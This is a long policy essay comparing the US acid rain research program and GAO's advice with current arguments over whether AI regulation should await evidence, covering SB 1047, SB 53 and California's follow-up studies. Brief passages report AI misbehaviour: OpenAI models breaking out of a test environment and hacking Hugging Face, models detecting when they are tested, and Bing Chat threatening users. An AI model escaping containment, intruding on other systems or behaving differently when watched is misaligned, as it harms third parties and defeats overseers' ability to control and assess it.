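Waiting for the study is better than permanent control because the government avoids twenty years of wasted spending in the more likely case. But controlling pollution while the research is under way is better than either. The study adds 24 to the result whether or not the government controls pollution in the meantime, so the study is no reason to give up the first ten years of control, which are worth 8.

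Waiting does worse if the pollution causes lasting harm. If ten years without controls reduced the damage that later controls could avoid from 8 a year to 4, waiting would yield 8 (20 × 0.4 × 1), and the third policy would still yield 48.

The table also assumes that the government acts on what it learns. If the findings lead to action only with probability q, waiting yields 40q, which is less than the 24 from permanent control if q is below 0.6. The probability could easily be that low in a legislature that opposes controls for other reasons. The third policy has a similar weakness, since a government may fail to stop a program that turns out to be useless. If it stops with probability r, the total is 24 + 24r, so a government that never stops still gets the same 24 as from permanent control.

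The third policy is much weaker when the government or the polluter must pay for equipment in advance. A utility that has bought a scrubber does not get its money back if the study shows that the damage is low. Let s be the unrecoverable share of the cost, and assume that anyone who waits pays only for the twenty years of control they use. Stopping wastes 60s in the low-damage case, which has a probability of 0.6, so the third policy yields 48 − 36s. Once s exceeds about 22 percent, waiting is better for a government that is sure to act on the findings. If half the cost is unrecoverable, the third policy yields 30, and waiting is better only if q is above 0.75. Once s exceeds two-thirds, keeping the scrubber running is cheaper than switching it off, so the policy's yield stays at 24.

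These numbers are invented, but they show why the design of an acid rain law mattered to the argument about waiting. A utility that switches to low-sulfur coal spends most of the money as it buys the coal, and it can switch back. With the scrubbers in the Waxman-Sikorski bill, far more of the cost would have been unrecoverable, although the Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that the heavy spending would come years after the law passed.

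### Decision analyses of acid rain

Some analysts tried to do this calculation with real data. Decision Focus, a consulting firm, built the utility institute's decision tree, ADEPT. D. Warner North, who worked at the firm, described the framework with W. E. Balson in a 1985 paper, *Risk Assessment and Acid Rain Policy*, listed in North's *Publications*. Richard Richels, who managed the institute's work on decision methods, saw the same risks of wasted spending and avoidable damage that GAO did. He thought the crucial uncertainties might last another five to ten years, or longer.

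An early application was to Minnesota, where the legislature had told the state's pollution agency to limit acid deposition. The analysts ran the model once for controls in Minnesota alone and once for similar controls across the region. Their inputs, as EPRI Journal reports them, were:

- about 150,000 acres of sensitive lakes in the northeast of the state, identified from models of lake alkalinity and a worst-case scenario
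- expert opinion on the effect of cutting sulfur dioxide from eastern coal plants by an average of 50 percent, as a bill then before Congress would have required
- a dollar value for damage, estimated from how much Minnesotans cared about the lakes for recreation

In both runs, the cheapest strategy was to postpone new controls and do more research. The analysts judged that the risk of substantial damage within a decade was much smaller than the likely benefit of new knowledge.

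Waiting may have been right for Minnesota, especially since the worst-case scenario for the lakes made waiting look worse. But the article gives no probabilities or dollar amounts, so readers cannot tell how narrowly waiting won. It counts only recreation on the state's lakes, which leaves out the Adirondacks, where more acid fell, and the deaths from fine particles that later dominated estimates of the cost of delay. The article also doesn't mention any chance that the state would get its answers and still do nothing, which amounts to setting q at 1.

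The method does not always support delay. The institute's staff applied it to a choice between two designs for a cleaner coal boiler, where each pilot plant had roughly a one in four chance of a good result. The analysis supported building both pilot plants, because the second plant's expected benefits were about eight times its cost.

### The Regional Acid Deposition Model

NAPAP built the Regional Acid Deposition Model (RADM) to estimate how much less acid would fall, and where, if power plants cut their emissions. Sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate only when it reacts with an oxidant, such as hydrogen peroxide in cloud water. If oxidants are scarce, some of the gas stays unconverted, and a cut in emissions may reduce the sulfate in rain by a smaller percentage. The shortage also changes where the acid lands, because sulfur dioxide travels about 480 kilometers on average and sulfate between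 1,280 and 2,400. Older models left out most of this chemistry.

Work on the Regional Acid Deposition Model (RADM) began in June 1983 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. NAPAP was supposed to have a documented model by January 1987 but got the version for its final assessment in January 1989. GAO's *Improved Atmospheric Model Should Help Focus Acid Rain Debate* (1989) gives several reasons for the delay. NAPAP officials had underestimated the job, and the project's director said that a growing list of interim reports had slowed it down. The Center told EPA in 1986 that it would not take part in the final evaluation, which it considered outside its mandate, and the project moved to the State University of New York at Albany the next year. RADM also simulated three-day weather episodes, while scientists studying damage needed annual totals, and converting one to the other proved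 harder than expected.

The delay mattered less than it might have, because other research was even further behind. Only the scientists studying lakes and streams had equations to calculate the damage from a given amount of acid, so those studying forests and buildings could not have used RADM's results even if the results had arrived on time. The model also needed forecasts of future emissions. These came about ten weeks late because EPA and the Energy Department disagreed about whether utilities would adopt cleaner coal technology without a law, a question that better atmospheric chemistry could not settle.

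The model was also not very precise. In two of three early tests, its estimates of sulfate and nitrate in rain were generally within a factor of 1.6 of the measurements. The head of NAPAP's atmospheric transport group thought its estimates might be accurate only to within a factor of about two, though he expected it to be better at comparing different levels of emissions. NAPAP did not expect to finish evaluating the model before 1992.

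GAO told Representative Dingell on 3 November 1989 that Congress "need not wait" for RADM before setting the first phase of controls, provided that phase cut sulfur dioxide by no more than about 25 percent, or four to five million tons. The experts it consulted agreed that older models could guide a change of that size. If the final target was about twice as large, the first cut was also unlikely to prove too big for any region. The first cut would also serve as an experiment, because scientists could measure how deposition responded. GAO said this was reportedly a key reason an EPA administrator had favored a modest program in 1983. Fisher and Hanemann make the more general point that the case for controlling pollution is stronger if doing so produces useful information.

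If oxidants were scarce, the first emissions cuts would do the least to reduce acid in rain, because the shortage is worst when emissions are highest. NAPAP's scientists still expected benefits, especially because less sulfur dioxide would settle out of the air as dry gas.

For the second phase, GAO thought waiting was sensible. Those cuts would not begin until the mid-1990s or later, and by then NAPAP should have finished evaluating the model, so Congress could have used the results without losing any time. GAO's advice to go ahead also applied only to sulfur. Under some conditions, cutting nitrogen oxides can increase ozone, so GAO wanted RADM's results before Congress controlled several pollutants at once. In 1990 Congress controlled both sulfur and nitrogen oxides and fixed the second phase in advance, which was riskier than what GAO had recommended.

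Most of GAO's case for a first phase had been available since 1983, when the National Research Council found no evidence of strong nonlinearity between emissions and deposition. *The I Ching of Acid Rain*, a 1984 article in the magazine *Regulation*, points out that the Council used the double negative deliberately and had not declared the relationship linear. That caution mattered much less for a small first cut than for a ten-million-ton one. *Two-phase framework for acid deposition science-policy decisions*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, proposed a similar sequence of interim controls, then an integrated assessment before any further controls.

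### Why governments commission studies

Governments also order research for reasons that have little to do with the value of information. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss described several ways officials use research, including one she called tactical, in which the findings hardly matter. An agency under pressure to act can reply that it is studying the problem, or blame the researchers if a policy turns out badly.

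Martha Feldman and James March observed in 1981 that organizations collect far more information than they use and then ask for more, partly because gathering it shows that they take decisions seriously. Officials can therefore commission a study they will never use without meaning to delay anything.

The closest statistical evidence concerns official inquiries. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity influenced when British governments appointed inquiries between 1984 and 2003. Inquiries mostly examine something that has already gone wrong, so the finding may not apply to a ten-year research program. Even a study ordered to deflect blame can uncover a fact that changes a decision.

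Requiring research to be useful to policymakers does not ensure that it will be. In 1990, as NAPAP was finishing, Congress created a research program on global change and required it to give policymakers "usable information". Pielke (1995), in *Usable information for policy*, found that the White House committee in charge had fallen short of that mandate. He blamed the legislative process, the participants' perspectives, and the way the United States had organized science since the Second World War.

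### Six tests of a study mandate

Examining a study's mandate makes more sense than examining the motives behind it, which are hard to prove and do not settle whether the study is useful. The acid rain case and the arithmetic above suggest looking for six features: a question whose answer could change the decision, a deadline, a trigger, interim measures, independence and the power to obtain data. Even when a mandate has all six, waiting may be the wrong choice if the damage in the meantime is large enough.

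Before deciding to wait for research, sponsors should be able to name a finding that would change their decision. The 1980 Act listed fourteen research items but no such finding. Whether the need for controls is proven is a poor research question because it may never be answered. GAO concluded in 1984 that the science neither proved nor disproved the need, and Congress still had to choose. But a precise question can be too narrow. A study designed only to count acidic lakes would have missed the harm sulfate particles do to human health, and reducing that harm later accounted for most of the estimated benefits of control.

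Waiting for research is a better choice when there is a deadline, because without one every unanswered question is a reason to continue. NAPAP missed most of its deadlines, but annual reports delivered on time would have been little more useful to Congress if they contained no recommendations. It is therefore better to set a date for the decision than for the report. Deadlines also favor quick research. Some effects on forests take decades to appear, so a five-year study could miss them and make the forests look safe.

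In the worked example, a trigger like the one in the ozone law raises q, but officials still have to make the finding. The 1990 amendments told EPA to study toxic pollutants from power plants, report within three years and regulate them if it then found this "appropriate and necessary". According to EPRI Journal (1991), the need for better data, which the utilities' own measurements had confirmed, helped persuade Congress to allow time for study. EPA finished the study in 1998, made the finding in December 2000 and issued national standards in December 2011. A trigger also gives both sides more reason to fight over the research, because more depends on the results.

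Interim measures reduce the damage during the study, and they can produce evidence that no model can. The best ones are cheap to reverse. Scrubbers are not, which weakens the third policy in the example. A measure can pass this test and still do no good. A token cut could satisfy the public and remove the pressure for a larger one, and a cut in the wrong pollutant could make another problem worse, as with nitrogen oxides and ozone.

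Independence matters, and it depends on who appoints the researchers, who can edit the summary and who decides when to publish. The White House science office, for example, changed the Nierenberg report. Even an independent panel can depend on others for its inputs, as RADM depended on emissions forecasts that two agencies with opposing views had to negotiate. Governments can also easily ignore independent advice, as the Reagan administration did when the National Research Council called for tighter limits in 1981.

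Researchers cannot answer a question if the people they are studying hold the evidence and can refuse to share it. But the power to obtain data does not help if nobody has taken the measurements. The Regional Acid Deposition Model (RADM) relied on emissions figures that were mostly estimates, and on high-altitude wind readings that widely scattered stations took only twice a day. The 1980 Act had ordered research on emissions, but only the 1990 control law made power plants install continuous monitors.

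## The argument for evidence before AI regulation, and the reply

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have heard the same argument that senators heard in 1984, that the evidence of harm is too weak and research should come first. Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues (2024) made the academic case for it that September in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign a bill on advanced AI models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

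Three months later, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should go beyond existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

### Reasons for waiting

Early rules may target the wrong harm. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a major law could do more damage than good if its sponsors did not clearly understand the risks. Casado thought some fears about AI had already proved unfounded. He said many people had called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He had also seen no meaningful example of faked audio or video skewing the 2024 presidential election.

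Rules may also entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers. In a podcast, Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado (2026), all of a16z, argued that uncertainty about regulation already favors big companies over startups and discourages developers from releasing open-source models. A rule limited to the most advanced models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, would exempt most startups. But startups that build on open-source models would still suffer if the large developers stopped releasing them.

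A third harm is that people would miss out on AI's benefits. Casado cited cars that drive more safely than humans and software that diagnoses better than doctors, and suggested that the best policy might be to invest in AI "rather than to encumber it". The acid rain debate had no close equivalent. Sulfur dioxide emissions had no benefit in themselves, so the only losses from cutting them were money and jobs, whereas a rule that holds back a useful AI system also deprives people of what the system would have done.

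Finally, rules can go out of date. In a transcript of the a16z podcast, one speaker said that every past definition of AI now looks "totally silly". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries, gives an example. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. This is a good reason to let an agency update the threshold, but a weaker reason to have no rule.

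Casado's claim that the risks were still "research questions and hypotheticals" was also easier to defend in 2024. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

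### Research first or no new rules

Bommasani and Casado both wanted research on marginal risk, but they defined it differently. Bommasani and colleagues define it as the additional risk from AI compared with existing technology, such as a search engine. Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI let criminals run twice as many scams of a familiar kind, the extra scams would count as marginal risk under the first definition but might not under Casado's.

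The two also differed on what to do in the meantime. The academics described their approach as a third way between strong regulation and none. They wanted more transparency about how companies design and develop models, early warning of dangerous capabilities, reports of harm after release, and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casado was content with existing law. His firm, a16z, wants governments to act against harmful uses of AI, and its proposals for federal law include the principle that AI should not excuse wrongdoing. But it opposes rules on how companies develop models until researchers understand the marginal risks better.

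In *The State of American AI Policy*, a16z welcomed a shift in Washington from "pause AI" to winning a race, and approved of a federal plan that emphasized open source (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). The firm also wants a better record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws, so that judges can weigh them when someone challenges a law for interfering with interstate commerce. This position is consistent, but in both cases the regulator has to justify the rule before the developer has to justify the product.

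Public officials have made similar arguments. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and several colleagues objected in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center on technology, dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, acknowledged "significant evidence gaps" in his foreword to the 2026 safety report, but he wanted to close them while innovation continued, and he endorsed commitments that take effect when a model becomes dangerous.

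Transformer, a publication on AI policy, proposed using commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then its developer must have safeguards Y in place" to tell who sincerely wants evidence. Anyone who wants evidence before regulation should be willing to name the finding that would be enough. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to keep terrorists from stealing it. Until a model had that ability, companies would only have to make a plan and test their models regularly.

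Bommasani and colleagues partly passed this test. They called for a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses, but did not write one. Casado did not name any finding that would change his mind.

### The case against a high evidentiary bar

The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in February 2025 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They call evidence irreplaceable, but argue that a government that demands too much of it will consistently neglect certain risks, because the evidence researchers produce about AI is lopsided.

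Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe that group in subtly biased ways. A record of safe operation is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

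The researchers are another source of bias. They come mostly from a few countries. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasized performance far more than users' rights or ethics. Many researchers also have ties to industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money or a job from a big technology company.

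These are good reasons to think that the evidence is incomplete, but they do not show how much harm it misses, so they cannot by themselves justify a costly rule. Casper and colleagues largely accept this, and they base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how developers do it, as a nutrition labeling requirement does. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

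Most of their recommendations are evidence-seeking rules, whose main purpose is to produce information. The acid rain program shows why such rules can matter, because its researchers had to rely on estimates of power-plant emissions.

The distinction also explains a disagreement over thresholds based on computing power. Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the numbers in American and European policy. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but think it is good enough for deciding who must register a model. If a registration threshold is wrong, some companies fill out unnecessary forms. The same error would be much more serious in a rule that decided which models a company could release.

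### Fifteen goals in seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals and compare how far seven jurisdictions had met them by February 2025. The comparison includes measures that governments had only proposed, which are marked as such.

| Goal | Met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute to study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil\*, China\* |
| Registration of advanced models | China, EU, South Korea | US\* |
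| Basic information on each model and its intended uses | EU | Brazil\*, China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | Brazil\*, EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessments | | China, EU, South Korea |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil\*, China, South Korea |
| Reports on use and effects after release | EU | |
| Description of security measures | EU | China |
| Records of computing power | | EU, US\* |
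| Description of shutdown procedures | Brazil\* | EU |
| Access to these documents for the public and officials | | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare developers' documents | | |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | |
| Reports of serious incidents | Brazil\*, EU | |

The EU was well ahead, with nine goals met and five partly met. China and South Korea had each met three. The United States, Britain and Canada had each met only one, by setting up an institute. Together, the seven had fully met 18 of a possible 105, counting only measures in force or enacted. The scores describe a single point in time and give every goal equal weight, even though an independent assessment probably produces more useful evidence than a label on a picture.

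Nine of the goals require developers to document something. Casper and colleagues think this would change behavior as well as inform the public, because courts could compare a careless company's records with those of its competitors. Without such a requirement, companies have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit.

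Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the goals would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This answers the objection for the largest companies but not for smaller ones, which would need an exemption. The second objection is that the information might lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the point of basing policy on evidence.

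None of the fifteen goals on their list obliges a government to act on what it learns. NAPAP also produced a great deal of information under a law that required no action in response to its findings, so the administration could keep saying that the science was not ready. Evidence-seeking rules would work better with commitments of the kind *Transformer* described.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report describes this choice without recommending a policy.

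Some of its findings suggest that waiting may not bring better evidence. Models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is a poorer guide to their behavior in use. In one experiment, training language models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points but barely changed their scores on standard tests. Scientists could also survey a lake in 1984 and again in 1990, whereas developers may replace an AI model before anyone outside the company has finished studying it.

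*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties, and revising the controls as more evidence comes in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that evidence should include simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. Lofgren's objection would be much weaker under that definition, because researchers can test whether a model would help someone plan a mass-casualty attack without waiting for one to happen.

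By July 2025, Bommasani and all of his original co-authors, writing with three new ones, had moved closer to Casper's position. They now wanted governments to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith and to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They had also come to see the dilemma as a reason for governments to speed up research through policy rather than stay idle.

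Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and his co-author Dawn Song for discussions, and Bommasani and Casper belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report. The two sides agree that scientists understand the risks poorly, that companies know things outsiders do not, and that governments should help researchers find out. They disagree mostly about institutions and emphasis. For instance, Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* for giving a leading role to the conference that Casper and colleagues use as an example of industry influence.

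Governments have begun to do some of what both groups asked for. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have started to introduce safety evaluations, disclosure rules, whistleblower protections or incident reporting systems, though it is too early to know how useful these will be.

### Who cites research to regulators

Companies that want policy based on evidence might be expected to supply some. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what people cite when American federal agencies ask for comments on AI. It covers 40 proposed rules and requests for information, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response and had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing short comments, duplicates and unusable files left 2,664.

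They used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Then they sorted each source into one of four types (research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites) and each commenter into one of six groups. Their statistical model adjusted for comment length, repeated comments from the same organization, and differences in citations between topics. The table gives citation rates relative to businesses, the largest group.

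| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited research articles 83 percent less often than they cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, but the two groups' rates of citing research articles did not differ significantly.

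Tran and colleagues expected businesses to be the most likely to cite their own work, but businesses were not. More than half of the 779 commenters they checked cited themselves at least once. Just 38 of them, from universities, companies, trade associations and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. About 42 percent of citations to research were to preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and no group relied on them significantly more than businesses did.

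The authors conclude that companies' sparse citations conflict "deeply" with their calls for evidence-based policy, and describe those calls as a potential delay tactic. Their data do not establish this, because they did not record which commenters had called for more evidence or opposed a rule. The companies that did so may not be the ones that cited little. "Business" also covers far more than AI developers. A company may have useful knowledge of its own products that it cannot support with a published article, and academics cite articles routinely. The study also cannot show whether the citations influenced regulators.

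Its results do count against the simpler fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Universities and civil society groups supplied more of this material than companies did, at least in written comments.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and acid rain as precedents

Casper and colleagues say that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation, citing tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They invite readers to guess who made three similar statements about acting without enough evidence. One came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco, one from Lofgren's letter on AI, and one from a 1990 paper on climate change by Fred Singer, the dissenter on the White House acid rain panel.

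The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that Lofgren was wrong. The tobacco companies' demand for more proof was unreasonable because researchers already had strong evidence that smoking was deadly. Whether the same demand is reasonable for AI depends on what researchers know about AI. The cases are also selective, since all of them involve dangers that turned out to be real. Casado's examples are no less selective, because he chose them from fears that he thought had not come true.

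To show bad faith, critics would need something like the testimony of S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's campaign to play down the risks of smoking and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues have no such witness from an AI company. They do point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani's 2024 proposal had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. That criticism is fair, but a possible motive doesn't show that anyone was stalling.

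In October 2024, before that criticism appeared, the academics added a note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. When all seventeen published again in July 2025, they listed several authors' company ties and accepted that calls for evidence had sometimes been used as an excuse for inaction, including by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

Casado had acknowledged a conflict of interest before Casper and colleagues published their paper. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he told an audience in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He thought people like him should have a voice but not lead the debate, and hoped academics would advise policymakers. Song, who appeared with him, gave a reason for caution unrelated to protecting companies. She counted 120 federal proposals on AI in a year and another 600 in the states, and called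 it "madness".

Casper and colleagues also include acid rain among their precedents, but it fits less well than tobacco does. The White House softened its own panel's report, but the utilities' research institute publicly accepted that power plants contributed to the problem, and the control bills would probably have failed even if no one had appealed to research.

The acid rain program is a better precedent for delay without bad faith. Moynihan seems to have sincerely wanted to learn more before acting, but his program still gave opponents of controls a reason to argue for waiting. The 2024 proposal by Bommasani and colleagues carried a similar risk. It set four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on the marginal risk of each, but no dates and no standard for judging when they had been met. Casper and colleagues point out that a published database of AI risks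 arguably met the first milestone before the proposal appeared. Without a standard, an opponent of regulation could still say that the work was unfinished.

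## AI study mandates compared with the acid rain program

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics to study the risks. Bommasani and his co-authors published their proposal the same month, and he became one of the study's two lead writers. Congress, Colorado and the European Union have also studied AI, or waited for technical work, before regulating it. The table applies the six tests of a study mandate to each case.

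| Test | California's first study (2024–25) | California's second study (2026) | Congress (2023–24) | Colorado (2024–25) | EU technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question that could change the decision | Too broad | Yes | Too broad | Partly | Yes |
| Deadline | None in the veto | 59 days | House only | February 2025 | April 2025, missed |
| Trigger | None | None | None | None | A start date for the rules |
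| Interim measures | Laws on narrower risks | The 2025 transparency law | A presidential order, later rescinded | None | Bans, and duties for general-purpose models |
| Independence | Academics, some with company ties | State agencies with four outside experts | Members of Congress | Officials, companies and advocates | Standards bodies that include companies |
| Power to obtain data | None | None | None used | None | None |

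### California's veto and the law a year later

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency and face clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the large models.

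Newsom's veto was a weak study mandate. He named no finding that would lead him to sign a bill and set no date for the report. He did promise to work with the Legislature during its next session, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported, and the legislative calendar then served as a deadline.

The choice of experts gave critics some reason to suspect that the report would favor waiting. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Two of the senior advisers, Dawn Song and Percy Liang, had joined Bommasani in calling for a high standard of evidence. Yet in June 2025 the group recommended disclosure requirements, outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It had circulated a draft in March and described its later changes in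 the final version, so outsiders could have spotted the kind of late editing that troubled Nierenberg's panel.

The group had no power to demand information, and much of its newest evidence came from the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists their disclosures since the veto. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A Google model had passed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks. The months of waiting brought new information, but the companies would probably have published most of it even if Newsom had signed the bill.

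Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, while the study was under way. After the final report came out, his office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawmakers cited the report in the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025), Wiener thanked him for convening the group.

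SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must say at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous and what the company will do about it, which works somewhat like a trigger set by the company. Developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

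The study did not settle Newsom's objection to regulating only the largest models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The expert group had called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Either Newsom accepted that view or the objection had mattered less to him than his message suggested. SB 53 also does not require audits or a kill switch, which was the bigger change.

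Newsom's veto is a case of delay by use, because he gave the lack of an empirical analysis as a reason for rejecting a bill. Casper and colleagues had cited the veto as an example of the demand for evidence. Nothing in this history shows that Newsom commissioned the study to delay regulation.

The actual delay depends on the part of the bill. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January, so the disclosure rules probably came about a year later than they would have under SB 1047. In December 2026 the state still did not require audits or a kill switch. But Newsom had other objections to the bill and might well have vetoed it even without a study to offer in its place. The veto caused the delay, and the study may have shortened it by giving him and Wiener recommendations they could both accept.

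The companies' arguments had also changed by 2025. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), while Anthropic supported it. The Reagan administration had similarly shifted in 1986 from relying mainly on scientific uncertainty to arguing for cheaper technology. In both cases, more research on the harm would not have answered the new objection.

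### California's second study

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. On 18 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger safety rules by 16 November. The options included a kill switch and outside checks on companies' safety plans. Both resembled parts of the bill he had vetoed.

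This was a much better mandate than the first. The agencies had to judge whether a kill switch would be technically feasible and effective (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*) and whether auditors should work inside the companies' laboratories. The answers could change what the Legislature required. SB 53 was already in force, so the companies still had rules to follow during the study. The study also took up little legislative time, because lawmakers were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, although Newsom could have called a special session sooner.

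The Government Operations Agency finished on time. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposed letting officials halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. The proposal sets a higher standard of proof than the ozone clause of 1977, which required EPA to regulate when harm could "reasonably be anticipated", and it would not require officials to act even when that standard was met.

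The report also recommended state safety standards for every stage of a model's training, development and use, and a power to cap the use of AI to design new AI systems, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts. If lawmakers passed a kill switch requirement in 2027 on the usual schedule, it would take effect in January 2028, three years after SB 1047 would normally have taken effect.

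It is too early to call the second study a cause of delay. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, had a reason to look active, but he ordered a quick study of specific measures and published the results. The decision will now fall largely to his successor, Xavier Becerra, and the new Legislature. If they let the 2027 session pass while asking for more analysis, the case that the study caused delay will be much stronger.

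### Congress and the attempts to block state laws

In the fall of 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. Their May 2024 roadmap called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and development, and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees. A House task force with twelve members from each party published 89 recommendations that December. Neither group had to answer a specific question whose answer would settle whether a particular law was needed.

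Congress then passed little AI legislation. Its best-known AI measure of 2025, the Take It Down Act, dealt with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated fakes. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Meanwhile, Republican leaders tried to stop the states from legislating on AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By March 2026, the White House and its allies had twice failed to pass such a provision by attaching it to unrelated bills (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

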